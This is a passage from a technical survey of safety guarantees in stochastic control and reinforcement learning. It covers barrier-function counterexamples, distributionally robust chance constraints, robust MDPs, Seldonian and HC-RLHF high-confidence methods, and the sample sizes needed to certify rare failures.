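The theorem is false. *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023), co-written by the same Andrew Clark, gives a simple counterexample. It uses Brownian motion with no control and no average movement, dx = dW, and the safe set x ≥ 0, with h(x) = x. The average rate of change of h is zero, which is never less than −x inside the safe set, so the condition holds. But Brownian motion that starts at x = 1 has a 32% chance of reaching zero by time 1 and a 92% chance by time 100,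 and once it reaches zero it immediately goes below. The average position stays at 1 throughout, which shows how a condition on an average rate can hold while individual runs fail.

The mistake in the proof concerns how often a random path crosses a given level. Clark chose a small positive level θ and divided time into periods in which h was alternately below and above θ. Clark showed that a lower bound on h held through each period in turn, and concluded that it held forever. But when Brownian motion reaches a level, it immediately crosses that level infinitely many times. As a result, So and colleagues show, all the crossing times in the proof are the same instant, and the argument establishes the bound only up to the moment h first reaches θ.

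Nishimura and Hoshino (2022), in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems With Quantitative Evaluation of Probability*, had already noticed that Clark's theorem contradicted another published result. In their example, a robot drifts steadily toward the boundary, and the controller satisfies Clark's condition by canceling the drift. At the boundary, only the noise remains, and it can push the robot out. When So and colleagues wrote their correction, they could cite five papers that had used the false guarantee. In 2025, So and Fan published a comment on Clark's paper in *Automatica*.

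### Reciprocal barriers and unbounded control

Clark also proved a theorem about reciprocal control barrier functions, such as B = 1/h, which grow to infinity at the boundary instead of falling to zero. The controller must keep the average rate of increase of B below a limit that shrinks to zero as the system approaches the boundary. Clark's proof used the same division into periods, so it had the same gap. So et al. could neither repair that argument nor find a counterexample to the theorem, but they proved the result differently, by bounding B with a simpler random process and showing that this process stays finite over any fixed length of time with probability as close to one as desired. A system that starts strictly inside the safe set therefore stays safe with probability one.

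Nishimura and Hoshino prove a similar result under a looser condition, in which B may increase at an average rate proportional to B itself.

The theorem for reciprocal barriers also shows what was missing from the condition on h. Let m be the average rate of change of h and s the strength of the noise in h. For B = 1/h, the condition becomes

m − s²/h ≥ −(a term that vanishes at the boundary).

The extra term s²/h accounts for the noise. As h approaches zero, the controller has to push the system inward at about this rate. If s = 0.2, the rate is 0.4 at h = 0.1, 4 at h = 0.01 and 40 at h = 0.001. No real motor can meet this requirement all the way to the boundary. The requirement disappears only if the noise weakens quickly enough near the boundary, for example in proportion to h.

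Some researchers had attributed the safety of reciprocal barriers to unbounded control. So and colleagues show that unbounded control isn't enough, because the inward push must also grow fast enough. Suppose the push is

m = s²γ/hᵖ,

where γ is now a positive constant, not a discount factor, and the noise never falls below some minimum strength. If p is less than 1, the system has a positive probability of reaching the boundary. If p is greater than 1, or if p = 1 and γ is at least 1/2, the system never reaches it, with probability one. The table compares two pushes for s = 1.

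| Distance h | Push of 1/√h | Push of 1/(2h) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 50 |
| 0.0001 | 100 | 5,000 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000 | 500,000 |
| Can the system reach the boundary? | Yes | No |

Both pushes grow without limit, but only the second grows fast enough. The reciprocal condition requires a push of about 1/h near the boundary, which is twice the minimum. A constant push corresponds to p = 0, so no controller of limited strength can guarantee safety with probability one under steady noise.

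Digital controllers have a further limitation because they update their commands at fixed intervals. Between updates, the robot moves under a constant command and continuous noise, so it may cross the boundary before the controller can respond. Under this model, the reciprocal controller loses its probability-one guarantee when it runs on a computer, even if the motors have unlimited power.

### Safety for a limited time

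Since unbounded noise often rules out permanent safety, Mestres and colleagues (2025) aim for a high probability of safety over H steps. Their probabilistic control barrier function requires that in every safe state the controller has an action for which

P(h(x′) ≥ κh(x)) ≥ 1 − δ,

where x′ is the next state and κ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If the current state is safe, h(x) is at least zero, so the next state is also safe with probability at least 1 − δ. This is the renewed one-step limit from the section on chance constraints, so the system stays safe for all H steps with probability at least (1 − δ)ᴴ. To keep the failure probability over 20 steps at or below 1%, an engineer needs δ to be at most about 0.05%.

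Checking the condition exactly requires the full distribution of the noise, so the paper gives four substitutes. One uses only the mean of Δ = h(x′) − κh(x) and an upper limit on it. Another uses the mean and standard deviation and requires

E[Δ] ≥ √((1 − δ)/δ) × the standard deviation of Δ.

The other two use samples of the noise, so they also have a chance of being wrong because of unrepresentative data.

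The margin must be larger when less is known about the noise. At δ = 10%, the condition on the mean and standard deviation requires a margin of 3 standard deviations, whereas 1.28 would be enough if Δ were Gaussian. At δ = 0.05%, the margins are 44.7 and 3.29 standard deviations. A controller may not be able to achieve the larger margin.

Simulations of a four-legged robot in a corridor one meter wide illustrate this trade-off. The runs lasted 20 steps, with δ = 10%, so the theorem guaranteed only that at least 12% of runs would be safe. In 400 runs per condition, all four conditions led to far fewer failures than the permitted 88%. But as the noise increased, they eventually left the controller with no permitted action, at a standard deviation of 0.03 for the condition that uses only the mean and 0.21 for one of the two based on samples. The conditions with fewer failures generally ran out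 of permitted actions sooner.

The researchers also tested a real robot on a slippery, slanted ramp. The robot stayed within the limits in four of five runs with one of the sample-based conditions. It consistently left the safe area with the original controller and with a safety filter that ignored the noise. Five runs are too few to check the probability guarantee, but they suggest that accounting for the noise helps.

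An engineer can sometimes recover a probability-one guarantee by changing the noise model. In the example with the safe range from −1 to 1, suppose the engineer assumes that the disturbance w also stays between −1 and 1, because larger values are rare. The controller that aims for the center is then safe with probability one under the model. If the real disturbances are Gaussian, the same controller still has a 44% chance of failing within a million steps. Requiring safety under a set of noise distributions would protect against some modeling errors, but only if some of those distributions allow disturbances larger than 1.

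## Chance constraints when the probabilities are uncertain

A chance constraint limits the probability of failure under an assumed distribution, so its protection depends on that distribution being right. Suppose engineers model a robot's sideways error as Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10 cm and keep the robot 23.3 cm from a wall to limit the risk of contact to 1%. If the true standard deviation is 15 cm, the risk is 6%. If the standard deviation is 10 cm but the errors are not Gaussian, the risk could be as high as 15.6%.

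Engineers usually have to estimate the distribution from past data. Zymler, Kuhn and Rustem (2011) warn in *Distributionally Robust Joint Chance Constraints with Second-Order Moment Information* that a plan that treats the estimate as exact often violates the constraint under the true distribution. A distributionally robust chance constraint instead requires

P(failure) ≤ δ for every distribution P in an ambiguity set,

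where the ambiguity set contains all the distributions the engineers consider plausible. If the true distribution is in the set, the true probability of failure is at most δ. A larger set protects against more errors but allows fewer policies.

### Knowing only the mean and variance

Suppose the engineers know the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the episode cost, but nothing else about its distribution. Cantelli's inequality states that for any x > 0,

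P(C ≥ μ + x) ≤ σ² / (σ² + x²).

Setting x = d − μ and requiring the right side to be at most δ gives the condition

μ + √((1 − δ)/δ) σ ≤ d.

Mestres and colleagues used the same multiplier in one of their barrier conditions. The table compares it with the multiplier for a Gaussian cost.

| Limit δ | Gaussian multiplier | Cantelli multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28 | 3.00 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 9.95 |
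| 0.1% | 3.09 | 31.6 |
| 0.01% | 3.72 | 100 |

At δ = 1%, the robot near the wall would need a margin of 99.5 cm under the Cantelli bound, instead of 23.3 cm under the Gaussian assumption. The gap widens as δ falls. Gaussian tails shrink very quickly, so the Gaussian multiplier grows slowly, while the Cantelli multiplier grows roughly in proportion to 1/√δ.

No smaller multiplier would protect against every distribution with the same mean and variance. With a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, for example, the cost could be 19.95 in 1% of runs and 9.90 in the rest. The cost would then exceed a budget slightly below 19.95 in 1% of runs, and would exceed it more often under a slightly different distribution with the same mean and standard deviation. Knowing more about the distribution can reduce the multiplier. If the engineers know that it is symmetric, Chebyshev's inequality lowers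 the multiplier from 9.95 to 7.07 at δ = 1%.

More data does not remove this conservatism, because a set defined by moments, such as the mean and variance, does not shrink to a single distribution as data accumulates (Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann, 2018, *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls*). The multiplier at δ = 1% is still 9.95 even if a million recorded runs look Gaussian.

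### When the robust constraint also limits CVaR

Unlike an ordinary chance constraint, the Cantelli condition depends on the size of violations, because large violations raise the variance. Policy 3, which has a cost of 10,000 in 0.1% of runs, has a standard deviation of 316, so at δ = 1% it would need a budget of about 3,155 instead of 25 to meet the condition.

A CVaR limit always implies the corresponding chance constraint. Zymler and colleagues showed that the converse also holds if the set contains all distributions with a given mean and variance, provided that the loss is continuous in the uncertain quantities and either concave or quadratic. Requiring P(loss > 0) ≤ δ for every distribution in the set is then equivalent to requiring CVaRδ(loss) ≤ 0 for every distribution in the set.

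The episode cost minus the budget is linear in the cost, so the result applies to the Cantelli condition. The two-point example shows why. The worst 1% of runs all cost 19.95, so their average equals the cost level that the other runs stay below.

The equivalence can fail if the loss rises more steeply beyond the limit. In a counterexample by Zymler and colleagues, a disturbance has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The loss is zero when the disturbance is 1. It rises by 1 per unit of disturbance below that point and by 4 per unit above it. By Cantelli's inequality, the disturbance exceeds 1 at most half the time, so the robust chance constraint holds at δ = 50%. But the disturbance could be −2, 0 or 2 with probabilities of 1/8, 3/4 and 1/8, which gives losses of −3, −1 and 4. The worst half of outcomes then has an average loss of 0.25, which is above the limit of zero, so the CVaR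 constraint fails.

When several linear limits must hold together, Zymler and colleagues multiply each limit's violation by a scaling factor and apply CVaR to the largest result. With the best factors, this method is exact except in degenerate cases. Suppose ten limits always fail together and δ = 10%. The union bound allows each limit a 1% chance of failure, which raises the Cantelli multiplier from 3 to 9.95. With suitable factors, the CVaR method keeps it at 3. Finding the best factors is a nonconvex problem, so an algorithm may only approximate them.

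### Cantelli's inequality in reinforcement learning

In *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tangri and Calliess build the inequality into a training method called Canary. It extends constrained policy optimization (CPO), described earlier, by requiring each update to meet two conditions:

- ((1 − δ)/δ)σ² ≤ (d − μ)²,
- μ ≤ d.

The condition on the mean is necessary because squaring d − μ removes its sign. With a budget of 25 and δ = 2%, a policy with a mean cost of 100 and a standard deviation of 1 would satisfy the first condition (49 < 5,625), even though almost every run would exceed the budget.

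To estimate the variance, the agent needs the expected value of C². Without discounting,

C² = Σ (cₜ² + 2yₜcₜ),

where yₜ is the cost incurred before step t. For example, costs of 3 and 4 give 9 + (16 + 24) = 49, which is 7². Adding yₜ to the state turns E[C²] into an ordinary expected sum of step costs, so the agent can estimate it in the same way as the mean.

Using the mean and variance also makes better use of each batch when most runs have some cost. Tangri and Calliess show that, under certain assumptions, the relative variance of estimates of CVaR or the violation probability grows like 1/δ as the limit δ tightens, if the violation probability shrinks with it. The relative variance of the Cantelli estimate depends instead on the share of runs with any cost.

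This advantage disappears for rare disasters like those of policy 3. Most batches of 100 runs contain no crash, so their estimated mean and variance are both zero, and the policy appears to satisfy the Cantelli condition at every δ. Tangri and Calliess acknowledge that Canary needs a dense cost signal.

Canary was tested with δ = 2% on three simulated tasks. In EcoAnt, a four-legged robot runs on a limited battery. In PointGoal, a robot must reach a goal among hazards. In IcyLake, an agent crosses a 4 × 4 grid with icy tiles. The table gives averages over the second half of training, across 30 runs.

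| Method | EcoAnt: over budget | EcoAnt: reward | PointGoal: over budget | PointGoal: reward | IcyLake: over budget | IcyLake: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 0.2% | 81 | 1.1% | 4.0 | 1.6% | 0.67 |
| CPO on the violation probability | 3.0% | 203 | 6.0% | 12.1 | 4.1% | 0.96 |
| CPPO (CVaR limit) | 4.8% | 48 | 4.5% | 7.3 | 35.4% | 1.0 |
| CVaR-CPO | 3.8% | 123 | 1.5% | 6.4 | 2.0% | 0.93 |
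| PPO (no constraint) | 69.4% | 1,321 | 51.2% | 69.0 | 30.8% | 1.0 |

Canary met the 2% limit in all 30 training runs on EcoAnt and in 26 of 30 on each of the other tasks. On PointGoal, CVaR-CPO met the limit in as many runs as Canary and earned a higher average reward, but it met the limit in only 16 runs on IcyLake and none on EcoAnt.

Cantelli's inequality does not fully explain Canary's results. At δ = 2%, the budget must be at least 7 standard deviations above the mean. The median distance was 6.1 standard deviations on EcoAnt and 5.0 on PointGoal, and no training run on either task met this condition at the end. At those distances, the inequality guarantees only that at most 2.6% and 3.8% of runs, respectively, exceed the budget. The observed rates are lower because of the shape of the cost distributions.

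The same measurements show the danger of assuming a Gaussian distribution. At 6.1 standard deviations, a Gaussian model predicts about one violation in a billion runs, but EcoAnt had about two in a thousand.

Canary also takes the mean and variance from the training environment. Suppose a policy has a mean cost of 10, a standard deviation of 5 and a budget of 60, so it just meets the Cantelli condition at δ = 1%. If a wet floor raises the mean to 15 and the standard deviation to 10, the guaranteed limit on the probability of a violation rises to 4.7%. To keep the 1% guarantee on such floors, the engineers would have to include the higher mean and variance in the ambiguity set, then either raise the budget to 114.5 or find a more cautious policy.

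### Wasserstein balls around the data

Engineers can instead build the ambiguity set around the recorded data. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one into the other. A Wasserstein ball of radius θ contains every distribution within that distance of the recorded one. If the data are positions, a radius of 0.3 cm allows every recorded position to move by 0.3 cm, or 1% of them to move by 30 cm.

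Suppose a robot must stay behind a painted line. In 100 recorded runs, its smallest distances from the line were 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 200 cm. We get the worst distribution in the ball by moving the nearest runs over the line first, until the total movement reaches 100θ.

| Radius θ | Largest probability of crossing the line |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 cm | 2.7% |
| 0.3 cm | 5% |
| 1 cm | 9.5% |
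| 10 cm | 31% |
| 101 cm | 100% |

At a radius of 0.1 cm, for example, the runs can move a total of 10 cm. Moving the two nearest runs over the line uses 6 cm. The remaining 4 cm is two-thirds of the 6 cm needed for the third, so the worst-case probability is 2.67%.

For a positive radius θ, Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann give a simple test for the robust constraint. With N recorded runs, the δN smallest distances must add up to at least θN. Here, with 100 runs and δ = 5%, the five smallest distances add up to 30 cm, so the robot passes for any radius up to 0.3 cm.

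With a radius of zero, the constraint depends only on the recorded runs. As the radius grows, it also covers outcomes farther from the data. If the engineers restrict all positions to a stated set, a large enough radius includes distributions in which every run ends at the worst position in that set. Since δ is less than 1, the constraint then forbids any crossing within the set and becomes a worst-case constraint.

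With more data, the engineers can shrink the ball and be just as confident that it contains the true distribution. The robust constraint then approaches an ordinary chance constraint, whereas a robust constraint that uses only the mean and variance does not.

The choice of distance determines which distributions the ball contains. A ball based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence around the recorded data contains only distributions that reweight the recorded outcomes, so if no recorded run crossed the line, the probability of a crossing is zero under all of them. If the reference distribution gives a crossing some probability, the ball has the same effect as a smaller δ. With a radius of 0.01, for example, a limit of 5% becomes a limit of about 2.5% under the reference distribution.

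CVaR is no longer always exact for a Wasserstein ball. Suppose the robot's nearest run had crossed the line by 40 cm instead of stopping 2 cm before it. The robust chance constraint counts that run's distance as zero, so the five smallest distances add up to 28 cm and the robot still passes for radii up to 0.28 cm. The corresponding CVaR constraint counts it as −40 cm, so the total is −12 cm and the robot fails at every radius. Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann criticize the CVaR approximation because it can lead to much worse solutions than the exact constraint. For a robot beside a staircase, however, an engineer may want a 40 cm violation to count for more than a 1 cm violation.

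The exact constraint is also harder to compute. It requires a yes-or-no variable for every recorded run, so the optimization can become slow with large data sets.

### Uncertain transition probabilities

A new policy visits different states from the policy that produced the recorded runs, so an ambiguity set built around the old costs or positions may not apply to it. Researchers therefore usually put the set around the environment's transition probabilities. *Fuz-RL* (2026), for example, uses all transition distributions within a chosen radius of a nominal model for each state and action, together with a safety budget. If the agent incurs a cost of 1 for its first failure and nothing afterward, a limit on expected cost under every model in the set is a distributionally robust joint chance constraint.

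In *Distributionally robust chance-constrained Markov decision processes*, Nguyen, Lisser and Singh (2022) study a simpler case, in which the engineers know the transition probabilities but not the distribution of the rewards. The expected visits to each state act as fixed weights on the uncertain rewards, so the engineers can calculate the mean and variance of the weighted sum. For the sets based on moments, this gives a convex problem that standard software can solve, whereas a Wasserstein ball adds yes-or-no variables.

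When the transitions are uncertain, researchers often imagine an opponent called nature that picks the least favorable model from a set of possible models. The set is rectangular if nature can choose the transitions out of each state independently of its choices elsewhere. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) notes that the set is usually assumed to be rectangular.

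A rectangular set lets the probabilities at each state vary independently, so it can combine conditions that never occur together. Suppose a robot passes a window and then goes through a dark corridor. On sunny days, its risk of failure is 2% at the window and 0.1% in the corridor. On cloudy days, the two risks are reversed. The total risk is about 2.1% on either kind of day. The rectangular set also includes the case of sun at the window and clouds in the corridor, which raises the risk to 3.96%. The policy would therefore violate a 3% limit under this set, even though it meets the limit on both sunny and cloudy days.

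Rectangular sets are common because they make the calculation manageable. For a fixed deterministic policy that takes action a in state s, let F(s) be the largest probability of failure from s onward. It satisfies

F(s) = max Σ P(s′ | s, a) F(s′),

where the maximum is over the allowed transition distributions out of s, and F equals 1 in failure states. As Grand-Clément (2026) explains in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, nature's problem is then an ordinary Markov decision process in which its actions are the transition distributions. For general sets, even calculating the worst-case return of one fixed policy can be NP-hard. Grand-Clément proves this with the same Hamiltonian cycle problem that made deterministic policies hard to find.

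The model must also specify whether nature chooses the probabilities once or can change them at every visit to a state. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, one action leads to a state with a reward of 1 and the other to a state with no reward, but the agent doesn't know which is which. After either action, it returns to the start. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy without memory tosses a coin each time and has an expected return of 2.37. A policy that remembers the first result can choose correctly from then on, which raises the expected return to 4.29. If nature could swap the two actions at every visit, remembering the result would be useless. Likewise, a robot may learn after a few steps that today's floor is slippery, but this knowledge has no value in a model that lets the floor change at every step.

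Small errors in the transition probabilities can also add up over a run. If the worst-case model adds 0.1 percentage points to a 0.01% risk at each of 100 steps, the total risk rises from about 1% to 10.4%. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) argues that this kind of analysis is too pessimistic because it treats the environment as an adversary. Less conservative methods consider only part of the set of possible models, so they protect less well against the models they leave out.

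A policy can violate such a constraint early in training. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) compares three methods on RiverSwim, a small test problem in which an agent swims against a current. Two earlier methods, RNPG and Robust CRPO, began with policies that violated the worst-case cost limit and took nearly 500 iterations to meet it. The paper's own method, RCVI, which adds information to the state, learned more efficiently.

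### Changes outside the set

Grand-Clément shows that if engineers build the set from data, the robust policy achieves at least its worst-case return over the set at least as often as the set contains the true model. A set with 95% confidence therefore gives a guarantee with at least 95% confidence, provided the environment has not changed since the data were collected.

The assumed pattern of disturbances over time can be wrong even when their size at each step is realistic. In *TCRL*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) study errors in an agent's observations. They argue that existing defenses fail against an attacker who coordinates these errors across steps, because those defenses treat each step separately. Their method trains the agent with an estimate of the worst-case cost. Under coordinated attacks, they report safety costs up to 190.77 times lower than those of earlier methods, which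 is the largest improvement across four tasks. However, the paper defines worst-case cost using the most costly action an attacker could cause, while its training formula uses the least costly one. This may be a misprint, but an agent trained with the printed formula would underestimate the danger.

Other changes may have no precedent in the data. Suppose a software update causes a sensor fault that sends a robot down a staircase 500 cm away in 1% of runs. If the robot had always stayed near its usual route, the new distribution is at least 5 cm from the recorded one in Wasserstein distance, so a ball with a radius of 0.3 cm does not contain it. The engineers had no reason to choose a radius of 5 cm based on the data from before the update. With that radius, the robot behind the painted line would also have had a worst-case risk of 22% and failed a 5% limit.

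## Confidence in the data and risk in operation

When engineers build an ambiguity set with 95% confidence, the 95% is a probability over the data they might have collected. The remaining 5% is the certificate error β, the permitted probability that unrepresentative data lead to a false guarantee. Both are separate from δ, the probability that the robot fails in a run.

Suppose 100 teams each collect their own data and certify a policy with β = 5% and δ = 1%. We should expect at least 95 to have a policy that fails in at most 1% of runs. Up to about five may have policies that fail much more often, and those teams can't tell from their data.

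### High-confidence policy improvement

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, describe how to replace a working policy using only records of past runs. The user chooses a minimum acceptable average return ρ, such as the estimated return of the current policy, and an error probability β. (The paper calls this probability δ.) The procedure has five steps:

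1. The algorithm puts a fifth of the recorded runs in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Using only the training set, it looks for the policy with the highest estimated return among those it expects to pass the test. This policy is the candidate.
3. It estimates the candidate's return from each run in the test set.
4. From these estimates it computes a lower bound on the candidate's average return that is correct with probability at least 1 − β.
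5. If the bound is at least ρ, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

The algorithm must not use the test set to search for a policy. If it tested two bad policies on the same data, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passed could be as high as 10%. A search may consider thousands of policies, so the algorithm tests only one.

The third step is difficult because the old policy produced the data. The algorithm multiplies the return of each recorded run by the importance weight

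product over all steps of π_new(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ),

which is large for runs that the new policy would produce more often. Suppose the old policy turned left half the time and the new one does so 90% of the time. A run with ten left turns gets a weight of 1.8¹⁰, or about 357. The new policy would produce such a run 35% of the time, but only about one recorded run in 1,000 looks like this. The estimate is correct on average, but it depends heavily on a few runs.

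Thomas and colleagues had published a lower bound suited to such data earlier that year in *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*. It caps each weighted return at a level c. If the n capped values have mean m and standard deviation s, the bound is

m − s√(2 ln(2/β)/n) − 7c ln(2/β)/(3(n − 1)).

With n = 1,000, β = 5%, c = 10, m = 0.8 and s = 1, the bound is about 0.63. With 100 runs, the bound is negative and therefore useless, because returns in the paper range from 0 to 1. Capping can only lower the average, so the bound remains valid.

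Student's t-test and the bootstrap need less data than the assumption-free bound, but both can have error rates above β. The t-test assumes that the average follows a normal distribution, while the bootstrap estimates its distribution by resampling the data. In Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a weak car must climb a hill, the assumption-free bound improved the policy safely with 900 recorded runs. An incremental version of the algorithm needed as few as 50 with the bootstrap. With β at 5% in all three test problems, the methods wrongly accepted less than 0.6% of policies in Mountain Car and none in a grid world or a digital marketing problem.

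Repeating the procedure weakens the guarantee. The 2015 paper stated that over k rounds, the probability of accepting at least one bad policy is at most 2β. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this bound to kβ. With β = 5%, the bound after ten rounds is 50% instead of 10%, and after 20 rounds it reaches 100%, so there is no guarantee. The incremental experiments also reused old test data in later rounds. Thomas and colleagues expected the resulting bias to be small, but when test data are reused, the formal guarantee holds only until the policy first changes.

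### Why 95% confidence does not make 95% of runs safe

The method guarantees a lower bound on the average return. An engineer can apply it to safety by defining the return as 1 − C/C_max, where C is the episode cost and C_max is its largest possible value. The lower bound on the average return then gives an upper bound on the expected cost.

A policy can cost 26 in 96% of runs and still have a mean cost below the budget of 25. With enough data, it will pass a test for that mean at 95% confidence. More data could raise the confidence to 99.9%, but the policy would still exceed the budget in 96% of runs.

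Thomas and colleagues warn that even the guarantee for the average is only approximate if the environment changes. They note that companies often retrain advertising policies every day because users' behavior changes.

### Seldonian algorithms

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, presented a more general framework in 2019. They call algorithms that follow it Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character created by Isaac Asimov, as Thomas explained in a press release from UMass Amherst. The user supplies a function g that is positive when a policy's behavior is unacceptable. The algorithm must satisfy

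P(g(returned policy) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − β,

where the probability is over the data. "No Solution Found" counts as acceptable, so an algorithm that never returned a policy would satisfy the condition. Engineers therefore also need to know how often an algorithm finds a solution.

The guarantee covers expected cost if g = E[C] − d, and the probability of failure if g = P(failure) − δ. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) gives the example of limiting the probability of harm to 5%.

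### High-confidence limits for language models

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, apply the framework to language models. Here a run consists of one prompt and one response. Using human comparisons of responses, they train a reward model that scores helpfulness and a cost model that scores harm. Their algorithm, HC-RLHF, then trains the language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping

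average cost + safety margin ≤ τ,

where τ is a threshold. The margin is at least twice the one in the final test, because a model may look safer on its training prompts than it really is. The final test uses 4,000 separate prompts and a t-test with β = 10%. At that sample size, the average cost must be below the threshold by about 2% of the standard deviation of the costs.

The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2-1.5B, 30 times with resampled data. Every candidate passed the test, and a larger evaluation found that all 30 met the constraint. They also trained a larger model, Llama 3.2 3B, once at each of five thresholds from 0 to −12. HC-RLHF met all five, whereas Safe RLHF, an earlier method without a final test, missed the two strictest. Another language model compared the two Llama models' responses to 100 prompts and judged HC-RLHF's response less harmful in 46% of cases, more harmful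 in 29%, and tied in the rest.

These results concern average harm scores. Costs can be negative, so harmless answers can offset harmful ones in the average. In the comparison with Safe RLHF, the cost model still classified between 1% and 3% of HC-RLHF's responses as harmful.

A cost threshold of zero has no fixed meaning in terms of harm, because the cost model learns only from differences between pairs of responses. Adding 5 to every cost would fit the training data equally well. Safe RLHF adds terms to its training objective that separate harmful from harmless responses around zero, but Chittepu and colleagues leave these terms out.

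The t-test can also fail when serious harm is rare. Suppose a robot crashes in 0.3% of runs, and a run costs 10,000 if it crashes and zero otherwise, so the mean cost is 30. A test of 200 runs has a 55% chance of containing no crash. The measured mean and standard deviation are then both zero, and the robot passes a test for a mean cost of at most 25. The true error rate is 55%, although the engineers may have set β = 5%.

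Chittepu and colleagues mention Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative. It requires a known range of costs but no assumption about the shape of their distribution. If 200 runs have no cost and the largest possible cost is 10,000, the upper bound on the mean is 865 at 95% confidence, so the robot would fail the test. With either method, the guarantee assumes that users send the same mix of prompts as in the test, but Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that users may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection.

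### Putting both probabilities in one guarantee

A guarantee about failures needs one probability inside another:

P_data(P_run(failure) ≤ δ) ≥ 1 − β.

The inner probability is over the starting state, the policy's random actions and the disturbances in a run. The outer probability is over the data sets the engineers might have collected.

*SMC-ES* (2026), a method for designing control policies, aims for a guarantee of this form. A run counts as a failure if it violates a safety constraint or if its total reward falls below a stated minimum. The guarantee therefore covers the reward of individual runs, whereas the guarantee in high-confidence policy improvement covers the average return.

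*PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2025) adds a third probability, that of drawing a state where the risk bound may fail. The theorem shows that, with high probability over the samples, this probability is small and the risk of an unsafe next step is bounded at every other state. A policy may visit the exceptions much more often than the sampling procedure draws them.

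To bound the overall probability of failure, suppose the worst about policies with false certificates, which is that they always fail. Then

P(failure) ≤ β × 1 + (1 − β) × δ ≤ β + δ.

| Certificate error β | Failure limit δ | Bound on overall failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 6% |
| 5% | 0.0001% | 5.0001% |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.1001% |
| 0.00005% | 0.00005% | 0.0001% |

The second row is a one-in-a-million claim at 95% confidence, which by itself bounds the overall risk only at about one in 20. To get an overall bound of one in a million, the engineers also have to reduce β, as in the last row.

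If a company installs the same policy on 10,000 robots and the policy's certificate is false, all 10,000 have a higher risk than certified, so running more robots does not average out the error.

Engineers can instead limit the failure probability averaged over both the data and the run. This bounds the overall risk directly, but it allows a few unlucky data sets to produce very unsafe policies. *Conformal Policy Control* compares Seldonian guarantees with its own and concludes that neither is always better. It describes high-probability bounds as more conservative but more protective against the worst outcomes.

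### How many runs a rare failure requires

Suppose a policy fails with probability p in each run and the runs are independent. The probability of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability is 5%, so

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

The 3 comes from ln(1/0.05), which is 2.996. For 99.9% confidence the number is 6.9.

| Failure limit δ | Failure-free runs for 95% confidence | Failure-free runs for 99.9% confidence |
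|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 688 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 6,905 |
| 0.0001% | 3.0 million | 6.9 million |

If each run lasts ten seconds, 3 million runs take one robot 347 days. A single failure raises the required number of runs to about 4.7 million. If the engineers retrain after a failure, they have a new policy and need new test runs.

A policy must also be much safer than the limit to have a good chance of passing. If its true failure probability is one in 2 million, it has only a 22% chance of completing 3 million runs without a failure. At one in 10 million, the chance is 74%.

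By this calculation, the 30 successful trials by Chittepu and colleagues put the rate of unsafe results below 9.5% at 95% confidence, if the trials are independent. This barely supports the 10% they allowed.

Raising the confidence takes few extra runs compared with lowering the failure limit, because the number of runs grows only with the logarithm of 1/β. The last row of the earlier table, where β and δ are both one in 2 million, requires about 29 million runs.

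For a failure-free test, the bound β + δ is pessimistic, because a policy that always fails would never pass. If a policy fails each run with probability p, the probability that it passes n test runs and then fails the next run is p(1 − p)ⁿ. This is at most about 0.37/n for any p, or about one in 8 million after 3 million test runs. But this covers only one run of operation. If the robot operates for another 3 million runs, the probability that it passes the test and later fails at least once can be as high as 25%.

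Simulators can produce millions of runs quickly, but the resulting bound applies only to the simulated environment. More simulated runs will not reveal a kind of failure that the simulator leaves out.

### Why tail averages also need many runs

CVaR averages only the worst fraction α of runs, so most of the data contribute little. In a test of 1,000 runs at α = 0.001, the estimate is the cost of the worst run. For policy 3, which has a cost of 10,000 in 0.1% of runs, this estimate is zero in 37% of such tests, although the true CVaR is 10,000.

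More runs are necessary even when the tail contains no rare disasters. If the costs in the tail have a standard deviation equal to their mean, estimating that mean with a standard error of about 10% of its value requires 100 tail runs, or 100,000 runs in total at α = 0.001.

An upper confidence bound on CVaR also requires a maximum cost. Without one, an event too rare to appear in the data could have a large enough cost to break any limit. Suppose the maximum is 10,000 and n test runs all have zero cost. At 95% confidence, at most a fraction 3/n of runs have any cost, and in the worst case each of those has a cost of 10,000. If 3/n ≤ α, the CVaR is therefore at most 30,000/(αn).

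| Limit to certify | Cost-free runs for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| Mean cost of at most 25 | 1,200 |
| CVaR of at most 25 at α = 0.1 | 12,000 |
| CVaR of at most 25 at α = 0.001 | 1.2 million |

With Hoeffding's inequality, the first row would require about 240,000 cost-free runs, because the inequality's margin of error is no smaller when every recorded cost is zero.

### A guarantee for every policy during training

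The training guarantee of Mestres and colleagues, from the first section, also has two layers. The inner layer is the expected safety cost of each policy, and the outer layer is a probability over the runs the agent happens to collect before each update.

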